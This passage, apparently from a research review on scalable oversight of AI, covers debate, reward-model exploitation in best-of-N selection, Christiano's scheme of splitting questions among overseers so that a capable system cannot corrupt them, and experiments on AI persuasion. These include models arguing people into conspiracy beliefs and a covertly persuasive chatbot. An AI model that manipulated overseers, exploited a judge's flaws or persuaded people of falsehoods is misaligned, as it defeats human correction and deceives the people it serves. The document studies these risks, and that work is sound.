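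One reply is that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which people evolved. People can also notice that a situation is strange and be suspicious of their intuitions. Dai accepts that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that this often protects people from manipulation by other people. He doubts that these checks would withstand much stronger optimisation, and mentions cults and conspiracy theories as cases where they have already failed.

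Irving is more hopeful, because he thinks overseers can decline to rule on some questions. Newtonian physics is wrong, but physicists know the range of energies and distances over which they have tested it. Similarly, overseers could accept arguments that stay within the tested range of a theory and refuse to rule on those that go beyond it. They would then be unable to use some of what the AI system knows, which might be a serious handicap if they were competing with other AI systems. Dai objects that nobody can say exactly where existing philosophical theories are reliable.

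### When more searching makes the result worse

Not all of a judge's errors favour falsehood. A judge sometimes rejects right answers, and a system gains nothing by seeking out those errors. Other errors, such as overrating confident writing, help good and bad answers alike. The risk depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are bad.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied this question for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

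V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Here u is an answer's rank by score among all the answers the model might write, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that rank, and N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's rank. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99^N, the same formula as for the judge who accepts 1% of bad arguments. With 64 answers, this probability is already about half. A flaw confined to the top 1% can therefore decide the outcome while barely affecting the reward model's average accuracy, and it is almost impossible to notice until N approaches 100.

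Whether a larger N eventually does harm depends on how large the rare errors are. Gui and colleagues model the score as true quality, which has a fixed range, plus an error.

| Errors in the score | Quality of the chosen answer as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normally distributed, so large errors are very rare | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace distributed, so large errors are more common | Rises, then levels off |
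| Heavy-tailed, so very large errors dominate the highest scores | Eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer |
| Normally distributed, but most variable for bad answers | Can fall below that of a randomly chosen answer |

In the heavy-tailed case, an extremely high score usually comes from a huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. The last case is perhaps the closest to persuasion, since a skilled persuader might make a judge's scores most erratic on answers that are wrong.

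Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real answers. They tested learned reward models on public collections covering five benchmarks and found failures only in code generation. *Whether or Where?* is a useful corrective to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey reporting that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. For best-of-N, the decline can happen only if Q turns downwards somewhere.

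But these collections had only 32 answers per question from each model, too few to reveal much about a flaw in the top 1%. The models that wrote the answers also stayed fixed, whereas a model in training can shift towards the judge's errors instead of finding them by chance. The survey cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grew predictably with stronger optimisation.

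### Opponents, retraining and facts

Supporters of debate reply that an equally capable opponent can expose an exploit. Irving gave an example in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. As majority leader of the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote. He would watch senators come and go, and call the vote when those present favoured his side. Irving regards this as a badly designed game in which Johnson had no equally able opponent. Such an opponent would have told everyone what Johnson was doing, and the Senate could have changed the rule.

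But Johnson's trick was easy to explain. A flaw in the judge's reasoning may be much harder to expose, because the judge has to use that same reasoning to assess the opponent's objection. The opponent may also win more debates by exploiting the flaw than by exposing it.

Judges can also improve once someone has identified a trick, because people can learn to watch for it and developers can retrain a reward model on corrected examples. If the judge in the example who accepts 1% of bad arguments halves that rate, a system needs about 200 drafts instead of 100 for the same 63% chance of success. This helps, but a machine can easily produce the extra drafts, while finding and correcting a judge's errors takes scarce expert time. Bowkis and colleagues recommend choosing and training judges carefully and giving them better tools, but they expect these measures to fall short.

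A judge's mistakes can also be corrected only if someone discovers that a verdict was wrong. In some tasks the outcome reveals the error, as when a program crashes or a prediction fails. Bowkis and colleagues note that repeated testing corrects mistakes less well in psychology than in physics, because psychological hypotheses are harder to verify. Developers can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, and someone then has to judge how much to infer from the results.

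A model may not learn the judge's errors even if training rewards them. Anthropic describes experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The strong model might copy the weaker model's mistakes, or it might generalise and outperform the weaker model. Anthropic also suggests looking for signs that a model believes its own answer, which could expose dishonesty even when the judge doesn't know the truth.

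Irving is wary of relying on generalisation. He expects a marked change once systems pass human level, and existing experiments provide no data beyond that point. He recalled that around 2022, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems.

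## The case for limiting what the overseer is exposed to

If a capable system can find an argument that reliably misleads its judge, one precaution is to keep any one judge from reading the whole argument. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal, began developing this idea in 2016. He suggested dividing a question into small pieces and giving each piece to a different overseer, who sees nothing else. A short enough piece may not have room for a misleading argument. Researchers have also tried blunter limits, such as capping the length and speed of a persuader's messages or the number of words a critic may use. Christiano's limit is much tighter, and he explained in detail why it might work.

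### Dividing a question among copies

The idea belongs to a training method called iterated amplification. A person who can't answer a hard question alone breaks it into easier ones, hands those to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the group's answer directly, which is much faster. With copies of the new assistant, the person can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

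HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of this process. A person answers a question with the help of perfect copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. It gives a rough picture of what one person's judgment could achieve with unlimited help. It also contains an enormous number of copies, all with the same weaknesses.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the question as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, limited set, and passes everything else along without looking at it. High-bandwidth overseers can use their common sense, and developers could start working with them today. But an overseer corrupted by an argument can include it in an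 answer and corrupt the next overseer. Christiano's proposal for protecting overseers relies on their being low-bandwidth.

### Random lapses and shared weaknesses

Christiano distinguishes two ways a cooperative person might fail. The first is a random lapse, and his example is an urge to watch the world burn that strikes one day in a million. Dividing the work initially makes this problem worse. If a task takes a thousand copies of the person and any one lapse can ruin it, the risk rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Reliability amplification lowers the risk again by adding more copies. For example, if three copies do each piece and the group follows the majority, a piece goes wrong only when at least two of them lapse. The chance of that is about three in a trillion if the lapses are independent.

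The other kind of failure is caused by what the person has read. Christiano uses the word "attack" for a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, such as a threat or a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Giving in to an attack is a systematic error, so extra copies don't help. Gradient Institute raises a similar concern about teams of AI agents that share one model. A single unusual input can make them all fail at once, and this can look like agreement from outside.

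Security amplification means combining people, or models of them, into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. It has to work against attacks that nobody has discovered yet, since the attacker may be more capable than the defenders.

### How hard an attack is to find

To say how hard an attack is to find, Christiano imagines someone who means no harm and makes up questions at random. Sometimes this person writes a random string of characters, and sometimes they ask about an event in their own life. Half the time they think up a larger question and then pick one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. The chance that this process produces a question Q is µ(Q), and the complexity of the question is

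k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance of producing the question. A question that turns up once in a thousand draws has about 10 bits of complexity, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20. Complexity therefore also measures how much searching an attack takes. A system that drafted questions at random would need about a trillion drafts to produce a particular 40-bit attack.

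The simplest attack that works on one person has complexity k_A, and questions below complexity k₀ are too simple to divide further. The proposal needs k_A to be higher than k₀ so that the group can keep dividing any question complex enough to contain an attack until every piece is below k_A and therefore safe. To succeed against the group, an attack has to survive this division, so it should have to be more complex than k_A.

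Developers could then build a group whose members are groups, which should raise the level again. Christiano wants each round to multiply the attacker's work instead of adding a fixed amount, so that no feasible attack remains after a realistic number of rounds. He is sure his definition of complexity is not the right one, but expects a better one can be found.

### Why a piece can be simpler than the whole

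The argument so far assumes that dividing a question produces simpler ones. Christiano gives the example of asking when an event happened. Someone might ask this to work out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Because many larger questions lead to the same subquestion, the random process is more likely to produce that subquestion than any particular one of the larger questions.

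Suppose each larger question has N subquestions. The process takes this route half the time and then picks one of the N, so each larger question Qᵢ that leads to the subquestion Q′ contributes µ(Qᵢ)/2N to its probability. Adding these up gives

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

A subquestion is therefore simpler than the original question if the original makes up at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to that subquestion, where N is the number of subquestions. With 16 subquestions, this limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. Someone who sees only the subquestion should have at least 32 equally likely originals to choose from.

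The following figures are for a 40-bit question that splits into 16 parts.

| Equally likely questions that lead to the same subquestion | Highest possible complexity of the subquestion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 bits |
| 8 | 42 bits |
| 32 | 40 bits |
| 64 | 39 bits |
| 1,024 | 35 bits |

Leaving context out of a subquestion protects the overseer who reads it, because a subquestion that could have come from 1,024 different questions can't contain much of an argument tailored to one of them. If the person dividing the question attaches most of the context to each piece, the overseer can guess the original question, and the pieces may be no simpler than it was.

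### How small the pieces have to be

Nobody knows how complex the simplest attack on a person is. Christiano asks how many questions developers could test on a thoughtful AI researcher who has been briefed on all the known dangers. Someone who makes up a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. Each attempt could yield many questions, and the testers would need to try only the suspicious ones, so he thinks testing 100 million questions is practical.

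He would be surprised if a search of that size found an attack on a careful overseer. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These are one researcher's intuitions, and he did not run the search.

Saunders works out roughly how much an overseer could read at each end of the range.

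| Kind of message | 10⁸ possible messages | 10³⁰ possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

At the level of exposure Christiano considers safe, the overseer can read about one short sentence. With so few possible messages, developers could in principle record the person's answer to every one and replace the person with a lookup table. They could then inspect all of the overseer's behaviour in advance, and a more capable attacker would gain nothing from its skill at writing longer messages. The developers would still have to recognise bad answers. Saunders also concludes, less favourably, that the group can do only what copies of a lookup table could do together.

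### Handling an argument without reading it

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for working with such small pieces. Each message contains a little text and some pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or other copies. A copy can open a pointer, ask a new copy a question, or reply. The group starts with the question of what it should do and builds its answer from many of these steps.

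Suppose a person fails whenever they read a certain phrase. In meta-execution, each word of a sentence could go to a separate copy of that person, who answers questions about that word. Another might know only that the sentence means [x] has the property [y]. The group could work out the full meaning without any member reading the phrase. Members can also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily steer them into producing the phrase.

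Persuasive arguments are harder to deal with, because the group eventually has to decide whether they are sound. Christiano suggests asking whether a conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], without showing anyone the whole argument. If a step is convincing only because it exploits a weakness, the group can divide it further. When a step rests on an intuition that people can't explain, the group can ask about many variations of the case and treat each reaction as only one piece of evidence.

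An argument might still convince people at every level, both those who read it and those who review an outline of how the group assessed it. Christiano finds it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument that would do this, and isn't sure that such an argument would count as "unreasonably" convincing. His difficulty in thinking of one is weak reassurance, since the worry is about arguments that people can't think of themselves.

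Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human overseer, and training a model to imitate the group could introduce new ones.

### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

The group as a whole might be unsafe even if every piece is safe. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, explains that a procedure with pointers and repeated delegation is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. An attacker could therefore try to write a question that works as a program. The group's members would run it by answering thousands of small requests, such as comparing two symbols, and none of the requests would look objectionable.

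Return-oriented programming, a known technique for attacking software, works in a similar way. An attacker who can't add code to a program chains together fragments of the code already there. Limiting what each member sees may even make such an attack harder to notice, because nobody can see what the fragments do together.

One reply is that a group able to run any program won't necessarily run the attacker's. The attacker first has to get members to treat a question as instructions, and questions that have this effect may be rare or work only occasionally. But k_A measures how hard it is to attack a person, so even a good estimate of it would not show how hard it is to attack the procedure.

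Things can also go wrong without an attacker. Christiano describes a group that asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound harmless, but by asking them separately the group ends up pursuing a rough model of the user's values as if it were exact. He would rather the group ask what it should do given its best guess about those values, because a group that remembers it is guessing has a reason to check. The people who design the division have to anticipate this kind of problem.

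*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the objection more general, arguing that a group of well-meaning members isn't necessarily well-meaning itself. Yudkowsky refers to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating symbols. The person doesn't understand the answers and can't use them to order a dish they like. Yudkowsky calls Christiano's group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", whose members each work for one day and pass messages without seeing the whole.

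He asks how members who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of it, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that takes a real grasp of calculus to design. Even if the group managed it, the members wouldn't understand the method, so they couldn't tell whether the group was using it for good or ill. If the group worked by searching for whatever its members approved of, he would expect it to end up manipulating them, leaving them in the same position as any other judge facing a more capable system.

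In his replies, which appear alongside the objections, Christiano accepts the difficulties as legitimate and agrees that well-meaning members can carry out a harmful search without knowing it. But he thinks harmful behaviour comes from specific optimisation pressures and doesn't arise just because a system has many parts. He plans to start with weak agents free of such pressures and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. He thinks the disagreement is about how far intellectual work can be divided, and he hopes to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two sides expect different results.

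Yudkowsky also doubts that the copies will be good enough. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but an imitation that people merely can't tell from the original could have any fault that people can't detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is not realistic. He wants a smarter overseer, with some insight into the imitating model's reasoning, to check for hidden faults. Dividing questions would then protect human-derived overseers only if the problem of finding these faults were also solved.

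### Skills that depend on seeing the whole

Some abilities, such as translation in Wei Dai's example, seem impossible to divide. A translator learns from a vast number of sentences and can't explain most of that knowledge, so it is available only when they read a whole sentence. Christiano accepts that translation would get worse as the pieces got smaller. With small enough pieces, the group might know no French and have to look words up in a dictionary.

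He thinks this may be acceptable, because the group could learn to use outside sources, including human translators, and weigh the risk of trusting them. Dai replies that the original problem then returns. If the group consults an outside expert in large chunks, it might corrupt the expert and then learn from the corrupted answers. If it uses small chunks, it loses the same information as before.

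Dai's larger concern is that being helpful may resemble translation. People understand requests by drawing on a sense of what others usually mean and want, most of which they can't spell out. An overseer who saw only fragments might take requests too literally without noticing their ambiguity. Christiano distinguishes such mistakes from a failure to cooperate. An assistant that misunderstands its user can be corrected if it still tries to keep them informed and in control.

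Other intuitive skills may be easier to divide. Christiano tried three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointed ears, and then defend the claim about the ears with a simpler one about the lines that form them. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano believes the honest side can win quite easily, which suggests that a group could recognise images without anyone seeing a whole one.

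Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth oversight would first require people to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, including about difficult philosophical questions. The AI would learn from those explicit steps, so it would not really be learning to reason from people. Realising this made him more nervous about the whole approach. He still sees a use for high-bandwidth overseers, perhaps as a stopgap for limited tasks over a limited time.

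### Experiments on divided arguments

Researchers can test much of this with people and no AI. Factored cognition is the study of whether a group can do complex intellectual work when each member has very little context. Ought (2020) tested this on short, structured arguments about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps, and the experimenters used these judgments to decide whether the main claim was true.

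Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Judgments were better than chance when the argument had one or two layers of supporting claims. The method worked by identifying implausible steps in the arguments for false claims, but it distinguished only some valid arguments from invalid ones.

The experiment gives modest support to Christiano's proposal, because it shows that people can catch some bad arguments from isolated steps. But the baseline was low, since a claim about an unseen review gives a judge very little information. Beating it doesn't show that judging isolated steps is as good as reading the review. The experiment also didn't test whether dividing an argument stops a strong persuader, because the arguments were about an ordinary subject and no capable system had searched for ones that would get past the participants.

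Christiano had suggested a test closer to the security question. Experimenters would pick a simple idea and see whether a person using meta-execution could make good decisions without ever encountering it, even when the questions were designed to expose them to it. He had spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about his claims, but he was unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

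### Pieces that still need judgment

Dividing a question helps most when people can judge the final pieces reliably. Existing methods of scalable oversight assume that one person can answer each piece clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people will be able to do this in research on whether an AI system is safe. One piece might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different, more advanced one. That question is short, but experts could still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relied on the experiment.

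Putting the answers back together is a further problem. Each piece of a safety assessment yields a probability, so the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, as it does in a mathematical proof when every step is right. The uncertainties are also often connected. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but 10% if all the doubt comes from the shared theory.

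Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others show up only when someone compares three or more papers together. This is a particular problem for Christiano's proposal, because an overseer who sees one small piece can't notice that it shares an assumption with another. Someone has to compare the pieces, and that person is exposed to much more of what the system has written.

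An AI agent could cut the material down to a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have fewer results to check and fewer connections to trace.

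Bowkis and colleagues think dividing questions is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if experts disagree about some of the pieces. How often that is true in safety research is an open question. They propose studying it on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, so that researchers can use the experts' answers to check whether a method has helped the non-experts.

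## How far AI systems can move people, and whether truth helps

Christiano could only guess how hard it would be to find an argument that makes a careful person fail. Researchers have since measured how far AI systems move people in text conversations, which is a less extreme effect. Most participants were members of the public, and most topics were political issues, conspiracy theories or quiz questions. Nobody was overseeing an AI system, but the experiments show a good deal about how people judge arguments from an AI defending a fixed conclusion.

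### AI against skilled human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people in early comparisons, though results varied widely from study to study.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The experimenters did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI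 about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. In every group except the ordinary online workers, the best performer won £1,000. The debaters also chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
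| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none of these estimates was higher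 than the AI's.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could get people to give away money. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

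These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The fading matters less for oversight, because an overseer often gives a verdict straight after reading the argument.

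### Why the AI was more persuasive

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in one condition, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

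They attribute this to throughput, the rate at which a persuader can produce content. A faster writer can fit more factual claims into a conversation. The cap reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

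It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. If that is the reason, the AI is doing in one conversation what a system does when it searches many drafts for one the judge will accept.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on talking people out of conspiracy theories, also suggests that facts help an AI persuade, though it may need fewer of them than the emphasis on volume implies. Telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened its effect by about 7 points. When told to be as brief as possible, it wrote messages half as long and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment set a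 much tighter cap, and even then the AI moved people about as far as the coached debaters did.

### Persuading people of false things

Policy opinions have no agreed right answer, so the experiments so far don't show whether an AI persuades people more easily of true claims than of false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In their first three experiments, an automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

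| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, neither the case for a theory nor the case against it was consistently more persuasive on average. But very large changes were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

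The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the AI with no safeguards argued for a theory, the experimenters told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from someone who knew which claims were false, and an overseer may have nobody to provide one.

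Telling the model to be accurate cut its power to promote the theories by almost two thirds, but barely affected its power to argue against them. One reason is that in about 15% of conversations the model did not really argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments were also weaker, because it had fewer false claims to use. Even without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

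In these cases, truth had an advantage because of how the model behaved, not because of the listener's judgment. That is encouraging for public debate, because developers can choose to build models that behave this way. It helps an overseer less, because the overseer is often trying to find out whether the system is being honest.

### Questions with right answers

Quizzes are closer to oversight than conspiracy theories are, because each answer is right or wrong and the participant has to choose an answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers while a persuader pushed them towards the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding.

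| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. If Claude argued for the right answer half the time, people who heard its arguments would score about 69% on average, slightly less than people scored alone.

Yet the quiz takers were fairly discerning. Compared with people working alone, those who heard Claude argue for the right answer made about 41% fewer errors, while those who heard it argue for the wrong answer gave about 22% fewer correct answers. Proportionally, arguments for the right answer were therefore roughly twice as effective. That wasn't enough to make listening worthwhile, because the quiz takers started with more than twice as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct.

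Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a much smaller advantage for truth. Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. In the conversations that allow a fair comparison, the AI talked people out of wrong answers 81% of the time and out of right answers 71% of the time. A judge who starts out right on 60% of questions and changes their mind at those rates gains from listening only if the AI argues for the truth more than about 57% of the time. For the discerning judge in the first section's example, the threshold was 27%.

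The size of the advantage depended on how confident people were. The figures below come from a statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted to the same conversations.

| Participant's confidence in their first answer | AI talks them out of a wrong answer | AI talks them out of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Participants who were confident and right resisted persuasion much better than those who were unsure, while those who were confident and wrong were persuaded almost as easily as the unsure ones. One explanation is that people who are confident and right often understand why they are right, and can use that to test the AI's argument. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

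The truth advantage also seemed to depend on hearing reasons. When the AI named an answer without discussing it, participants were about as likely to follow it when the answer was false as when it was true.

Arguing for the truth may give a more capable persuader less of an advantage. In an experiment comparing GPT-5 with human advisers, the humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The experiment was too small to establish that the advantage differed between GPT-5 and the humans, but Jones and colleagues point to earlier work in which it was also smaller for more skilled AI persuaders.

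### Persuasiveness and accuracy

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a model made more persuasive may not stay accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

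The most effective of eight prompting strategies was to instruct the model to provide facts and evidence. When the experimenters used it with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For open-source models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, even though the reward model was not trained to prefer false claims.

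The falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. When the researchers told a large open-source model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones after accounting for the total number of claims. People therefore don't seem to prefer falsehoods, but they don't filter them out either. In the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

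### Small effects outside the laboratory

All of these experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation would happen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when such conversations have to arise naturally. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, without telling users, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

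Eight weeks of covert argument moved participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations with the users it was meant to persuade, and 40% of those users never encountered it. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic that could easily come up in everyday conversations, and later added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities.

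But rarity explains only part of the gap. The researchers estimate that among users who encountered a covert argument because of the instruction, the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded. The mentions may have been too brief to have much effect, since the covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

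Users exposed to the covert argument rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully would probably have more effect, but it would also be easier to catch.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to a persuader better than any human, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is much harder. Chatbots get few chances to persuade people about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that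 elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

The lack of visible effects is good evidence against very large ones, but smaller effects would be easy to miss. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign with that advantage would do somewhat better than its rivals, but the difference would be hard to detect in an election result.

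Ordinary use might produce even smaller effects than the field experiment did, because participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, and the topic was one on which views should be easy to move. But the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a chatbot built to persuade might have larger effects. Their results are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, because AI systems persuade people well in sustained arguments, but such arguments are rare in everyday use.

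### What carries over to overseers

Overseers can't rely on that second fact for protection. Their job is to read the system's argument, so their situation resembles the open conversation, and the system doesn't have to find a chance to make its case or hold their interest. But overseers know that the system may be trying to win their approval, have often been chosen for their knowledge, and may have the time and money to check what it says.

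**Knowing that the AI is arguing a case.** The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably make it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more specific warning, that AI systems can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the change in people's political views by about half. Such a warning would help an overseer only if it reduced the effect of bad arguments more than that of good ones.

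Knowing that the persuader is an AI may even make people easier to persuade. Geoff Tomaino and a colleague had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino reports that people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They saw little point in arguing because they assumed an AI's position was fixed.

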